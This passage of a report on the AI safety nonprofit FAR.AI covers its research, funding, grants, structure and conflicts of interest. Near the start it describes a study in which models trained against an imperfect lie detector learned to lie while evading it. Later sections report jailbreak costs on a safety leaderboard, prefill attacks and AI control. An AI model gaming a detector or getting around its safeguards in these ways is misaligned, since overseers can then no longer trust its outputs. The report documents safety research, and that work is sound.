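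The amount of lying depended heavily on how the model learned from these scores. In one method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score well, so it can happen upon lies that the detector misses. When the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers. With a detector that caught 95%, one GRPO model lied in only 8%. The other method, DPO, uses a fixed set of answers, which gives the model much less chance to experiment. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

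A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Developers often treat this penalty as a way to keep a model's writing sensible, so some could weaken it without realising that it also helps keep the model honest.

The study used one artificial dataset, a fixed scoring rule in place of real reviewers, and mainly an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the approach would work for much larger models, which may learn to evade a detector from fewer examples. Companies may also be unwilling to use such a strong penalty. The exact thresholds therefore shouldn't guide anyone training a frontier model, but the general warning about weak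 detectors and free experimentation is well supported. The UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the research.

### Did FAR scale what worked?

In *What's New at FAR.AI*, FAR described its method as exploring many directions and "scaling up those that show the greatest promise." The Go project fits that description best. The second adversary took about 100 times as much computing to train as the first, and FAR went on to study defences and then language models. This was a sensible choice because the weakness had survived every serious attempt to remove it. The lie-detector study also examines whether a safeguard still works once something has learned to get around it.

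In other projects, early promise was a much less reliable sign of later success. In mid-2022, probably the most impressive result came from 100 written comments, but it failed when the researchers repeated the work with other people's comments. The first Go adversary seemed to exploit a loophole that one extra rule could close. FAR's researchers learned how serious the problem was only because they kept working on the project after closing that loophole. This is a reason to give a team time rather than judge each project by its first paper.

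What happened to a project depended on its people at least as much as on its results. Perez and Tamkin both went to Anthropic, which had its own engineers and far more computing power. Their ideas may have done more good there, but FAR could hardly build a large programme around a lead who had left. An incubator for outside researchers will always face this problem, since frontier labs most want to hire the leads whose projects succeed.

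Gleave, who stayed, ran FAR and co-wrote both the Go attack paper and the lie-detector study. FAR probably expanded the Go work both because it was the strongest and because it was in the chief executive's own field. A project that FAR expanded while the project's lead remained at a university would help separate these two reasons, but none of the five fits that description.

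## From a service for others to an institute with its own agendas

In August 2022, Gleave said that FAR might bring some or all of its research leads in-house. By December 2023, FAR was doing most of its research itself. *What's New at FAR.AI*, its round-up for that month, lists 12 full-time staff, five of them technical, and 13 papers. FAR still invited outside researchers to collaborate on projects, but it no longer advertised a team they could borrow. It said it wished it could help more agendas, but "the time of our researchers and engineers is limited."

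### Why the research moved in-house

Five people can't support many agendas, so FAR's explanation is certainly true. It explains why the lending service stayed small, but it doesn't explain why FAR's own projects got priority when those five people were assigned.

Part of the change was only in what the work was called. FAR's core partners in 2022 were its own leaders, most of them still doctoral students. Once Gleave had finished his doctorate and was running FAR, a project such as the attack on KataGo became in-house research, though many of the same people worked on it.

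FAR also became a charity in its own right in October 2022, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, so it could replace contractors with employees. Employees need work all year round, which is probably easier to provide with its own agendas than with requests from professors.

The shortage of supervisors may have mattered as well. At the end of 2023 FAR was especially keen to hire senior engineers, and scientists with "a vision for a novel agenda". Its later salaries also suggest that such people were hard to find. The job-listing site Jobera gives a range of $170,000 to $270,000 for FAR's 2026 research lead opening. *Head of Engineering (Research)* offered $200,000 to $350,000, while an engineer could earn at most $190,000. Senior people are paid more almost everywhere, so this is weak evidence. Still, an in-house lead can both set the research question and supervise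 the engineers, whereas a busy outside lead would leave most of the supervision to FAR.

Gleave was still interested in the original idea in October 2023. The notes to his interview that month on the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show* list three of his ideas for impact: a shared computing cluster, an "agency model" to support safety researchers, and a consumer report on the safety of AI models. FAR soon had the cluster, and in 2026 it published something very like the consumer report. It did not take up the agency again, although that idea was the closest of the three to its launch plan. The notes don't make clear whether Gleave wanted FAR or somebody else to build the agency.

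### What FAR offered outsiders instead

FAR had by then found cheaper ways to help. In March 2023 it opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley that soon had about 40 members, including staff of the research group AI Impacts and the training programme MATS. It also ran workshops, including one in New Orleans that December that introduced 140 machine learning researchers to safety work and to possible collaborators. A similar workshop in San Diego in December 2025 drew more than 300 people, according to FAR's *News* page. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) puts attendance at the Seoul workshop in July 2026 at nearly 200.

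Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended at least six grants to FAR in 2024. The largest was for regranting, meaning that FAR would pass the money on to researchers of its choice. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates this grant to June. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* covers the funding for the events and the office, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* covers the unrestricted funding.

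| Purpose of the 2024 grant | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting to outside researchers | $12 million | not stated |
| General support | $2.16 million | three years |
| Events and outreach | $1.8 million | two years |
| FAR.Labs office | $1.7 million | three years |
| Projects by Perez's mentees (January) | $645,750 | not stated |
| Projects by Perez's mentees (July) | $2.4 million, later $680,000 | not stated |

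The grants total about $19 million, using the lower figure for the July grant. About 63% was for FAR to give away, and 11% was general support, the only part it could freely spend on engineers. General support was $720,000 a year, enough for four to nine engineers at the salaries FAR was then advertising, if FAR spent it on nothing else. At the end of 2023, FAR wanted five more technical staff and had secured money for one or two. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, then gave it far more for helping outsiders than for employing engineers. Whether FAR asked for that split or Open Philanthropy preferred it, the money made it easier to support academics with grants than with staff.

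The office was also cheap per person. Its grant works out at roughly $14,000 per member per year, about a quarter of the price of FAR's cheapest six-month engineering contract in 2022, though membership didn't include any engineering work.

Regranting comes closer to the original purpose, because a professor with a grant can hire an engineer. At FAR's 2022 rates, $12 million would have paid for 58 to 115 years of full-time engineering. FAR's *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients. Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying how superhuman systems fail, and Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is trying to explain their decisions in games such as Go. Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is automating red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is making models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

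All four projects are close to FAR's own research. FAR also considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more applicants, though it planned open calls later. In 2022 Gleave worried that valuable small agendas lacked institutional support. A nomination system is quite likely to miss those agendas, since somebody well known must first notice the researcher. So the programme helps academics, but it is a poor way to find neglected ideas.

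The grants for Perez's mentees preserve more of the 2022 design, since independent researchers work under a lead FAR does not employ. But the second grant, from July 2024, shrank. Open Philanthropy first listed it as $2.4 million. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* reproduces a later version of the entry, which lists $680,000 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025. There is no explanation for the change, and the projects may simply have needed less.

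FAR has since also revived the stepping stone for newcomers. In early 2026 it announced paid fellowships in its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*. Each lasts three to six months, covers one research project and offers a path to a permanent job. The fellowships are shorter than the 2022 contracts, and fellows join FAR's team instead of a professor's, but the arrangement is otherwise similar.

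Academics can now get money and contacts from FAR, and newcomers can get training. This leaves out recruiting and managing engineers for research leads who have never done it, which was the main thing FAR had added to what BERI already offered.

### From research to adoption

On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Full-Stack AI Safety* in September 2025, Gleave gave a broader reason for doing so much within one organization. He said that most safety nonprofits pick a niche, develop something and hand it off, "but there's no one to pick it up."

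FAR's current design is meant to prevent this. Its website, under the heading *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, sets out five activities:

1. FAR's own researchers develop new methods.
2. Events and grants bring other researchers to work on those methods.
3. FAR turns the best results into prototypes at close to the scale of the leading models.
4. It promotes their use by testing models before release, consulting for companies and training government staff.
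5. It publishes safety rankings and advises governments, to give companies a reason to invest in safety.

Gleave illustrated the sequence with the work on lie detectors. After the first small study, FAR would repeat the method on open models several orders of magnitude larger and try to break it with models trained to be very deceptive. If the method still worked, FAR would release more honest versions of well-known models, persuade developers to adopt the method, and then ask governments to recommend it or something at least as good.

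In June 2026 FAR reported tests across the Llama and Qwen families of open models. Larger models showed less undetected deception, provided the detector's training data covered the material used in fine-tuning. This eases the earlier doubt about whether the method would work on larger models. No developer is publicly known to train a product this way yet.

The risk of work being dropped when one group hands it to another is a good reason to keep a team together. An engineer on a six-month loan could hardly take an idea from first experiment to prototype and then on to a company. But Gleave gave this reason almost two years after FAR had moved its research in-house, so it is better evidence of why FAR kept its research there than of why it made the change.

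Gleave granted that an organisation covering fewer stages can be more focused, and said he would love to have more competitors so that FAR didn't have to do so many different things. He was open to splitting parts off, which FAR had already done once. The Safe AI Forum, which runs meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, began as a project under FAR's fiscal sponsorship and became an independent nonprofit in 2025. FAR itself had started the same way. The Forum is one of the clearest cases of FAR incubating a project and spinning it off, although its work is diplomacy rather than research.

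FAR also sometimes builds on work that others started. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. FAR co-hosts the field's conference, which 200 people attended in April 2026.

### A larger organisation with different customers

FAR announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). It planned to at least double its research team within a year, start a team on the technical side of AI regulation, and train at least 20 fellows annually. It also aimed for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, a target that can't be checked without knowing what counts as a breakthrough.

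By about the end of 2025 FAR had more than 40 staff and more than 40 papers, roughly three times the 2023 figures. Technical staff had also tripled, from five to 15, but were still a minority. Doubling them in a year looked ambitious, since only one of the seven new colleagues announced in FAR's early 2026 newsletter was a researcher. Gleave had said that the chief operating officer would probably be the most important hire of 2025. FAR filled the post around the turn of the year, but by November 2026 its website listed someone else in it. FAR does not seem to have published a newer headcount, so it is hard to tell how far the expansion has progressed.

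One of FAR's new jobs looks much like its old service. By early 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had chosen FAR to lead a group that will assess whether AI models make it easier to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years building risk scenarios and thresholds, developing tests, trying to break models' safeguards, and briefing the Commission. The other two full members are SaferAI and SecureBio, which confirmed FAR's leading role (SecureBio, 2026). FAR will also do red-teaming on harmful manipulation under a separate part of the tender.

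Under this contract, the Commission sets the questions and FAR supplies the technical team, much as the founders offered to do for academics in 2022. Unlike most professors, the Commission has a budget, though not an enormous one. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) describes six lots, which would average €1.5 million each, and FAR shares its lot with two partners and three subcontractors. The contract matters more for FAR's influence on regulation than for its finances.

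### What would have happened without FAR?

The number of staff, papers and grants is a measure of FAR's activity, but very weak evidence of what the field would have lacked without it. There seems to be no independent evaluation of FAR's work as a whole. Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe what the money is for in a sentence or two and give almost no explanation of why FAR deserved it. The repeated grants suggest that Open Philanthropy is satisfied, but it had backed the project since before its launch. The Commission is more detached, because FAR had to bid for that contract. Its decision is decent evidence that FAR is good at testing models, but has little bearing on whether FAR is good at finding and growing research agendas.

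The value FAR added probably varies a lot between activities. Tramèr runs an established research group and could probably have found money elsewhere, whereas an unknown researcher's project might not happen without a grant. Redwood might have been able to run its conference with another partner. FAR could learn more by asking its grantees, office members and workshop guests what they would have done otherwise, as BERI did with its users in 2022.

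The careers of former staff would be another test of the model, since half of its original purpose was to give people a way into the field. Of the four leaders in the launch post, FAR's website now features only Gleave. Kellin Pelrine, who worked out how the Go attack succeeded, is FAR's head of technology for frontier safety, so at least one early contributor built a career there. FAR doesn't appear to have published where its early engineers went. If most of them now do safety research, the 2022 model succeeded in a way that counting papers wouldn't measure.

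### Who pays FAR, and whom it tests

FAR argues that a wider range of funders protects its independence and helps it survive changes in what donors want. This is sensible, but it is unclear how much FAR has diversified its funding. Its announcement of the $30 million lists five principal supporters but not how much each gave. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed first and may still provide most of the money. That same winter, FAR asked its newsletter's readers for introductions to funders outside the usual AI safety circle, so it evidently did not yet consider its funding diverse enough.

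Another of the five, the AI Safety Fund, is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs set up. Some of the diversification therefore brings FAR closer to the companies it studies.

FAR also works for such companies directly. Its policy is to charge them market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, and to cap income from AI developers, including charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its revenue. If FAR took in $10 million in a year, the cap would be $1 million, enough to pay five to ten engineers. This limit keeps FAR from depending on any company for survival, though losing the income would still hurt. FAR promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work, but the policy page gives no figure.

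Confidentiality is a harder problem. FAR often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models, although it says it never signs away its freedom to comment on publicly available models and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise how companies treat outside testers, citing tangled non-disclosure agreements and labs' motive to play down what testers find. They say established organisations such as FAR are hardly better off than individuals.

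The conflict of interest is most serious in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a ranking that FAR published in July 2026. FAR built a toolkit that combines known tricks into a vast range of attacks, and ran the same attacks on four companies' models. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. Finding an attack that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

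FAR had previously advertised its work with OpenAI on safeguards for a new model, and OpenAI is one of the two companies that did well in the ranking. In the launch post, FAR calls the ranking independent but does not state whether any of the four companies pays it. The results may well be right, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have spent more on defences. FAR has also embarrassed both companies before. In 2023 it published ways to strip the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4, and it later reported major problems in a new Anthropic model on the day of its release.

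But a company could gain an advantage without any favouritism. If FAR tests a model before release and the developer fixes the problems FAR finds, the model will later do better against FAR's toolkit, though perhaps not against other toolkits. Models that anyone can download are less of a concern, because FAR can study them without a company's permission. In November 2026, FAR reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the attacker had written the opening of the model's answer.

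Gleave anticipated some of this in 2025. Asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether FAR might become a private regulator, he replied that it was on good terms with companies and governments because it had no hard power over them, and that an oversight role would weaken its ability to bring people together. The leaderboard is a step towards such a role. FAR published it alongside a minimum standard for safeguards, and suggested that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. If they do, a company's sales could depend on a test designed by an organisation that may also be its paid consultant. FAR could remove much of the doubt by listing its paid work next to the ranking and having another group repeat the tests with attacks that none of FAR's clients has seen.
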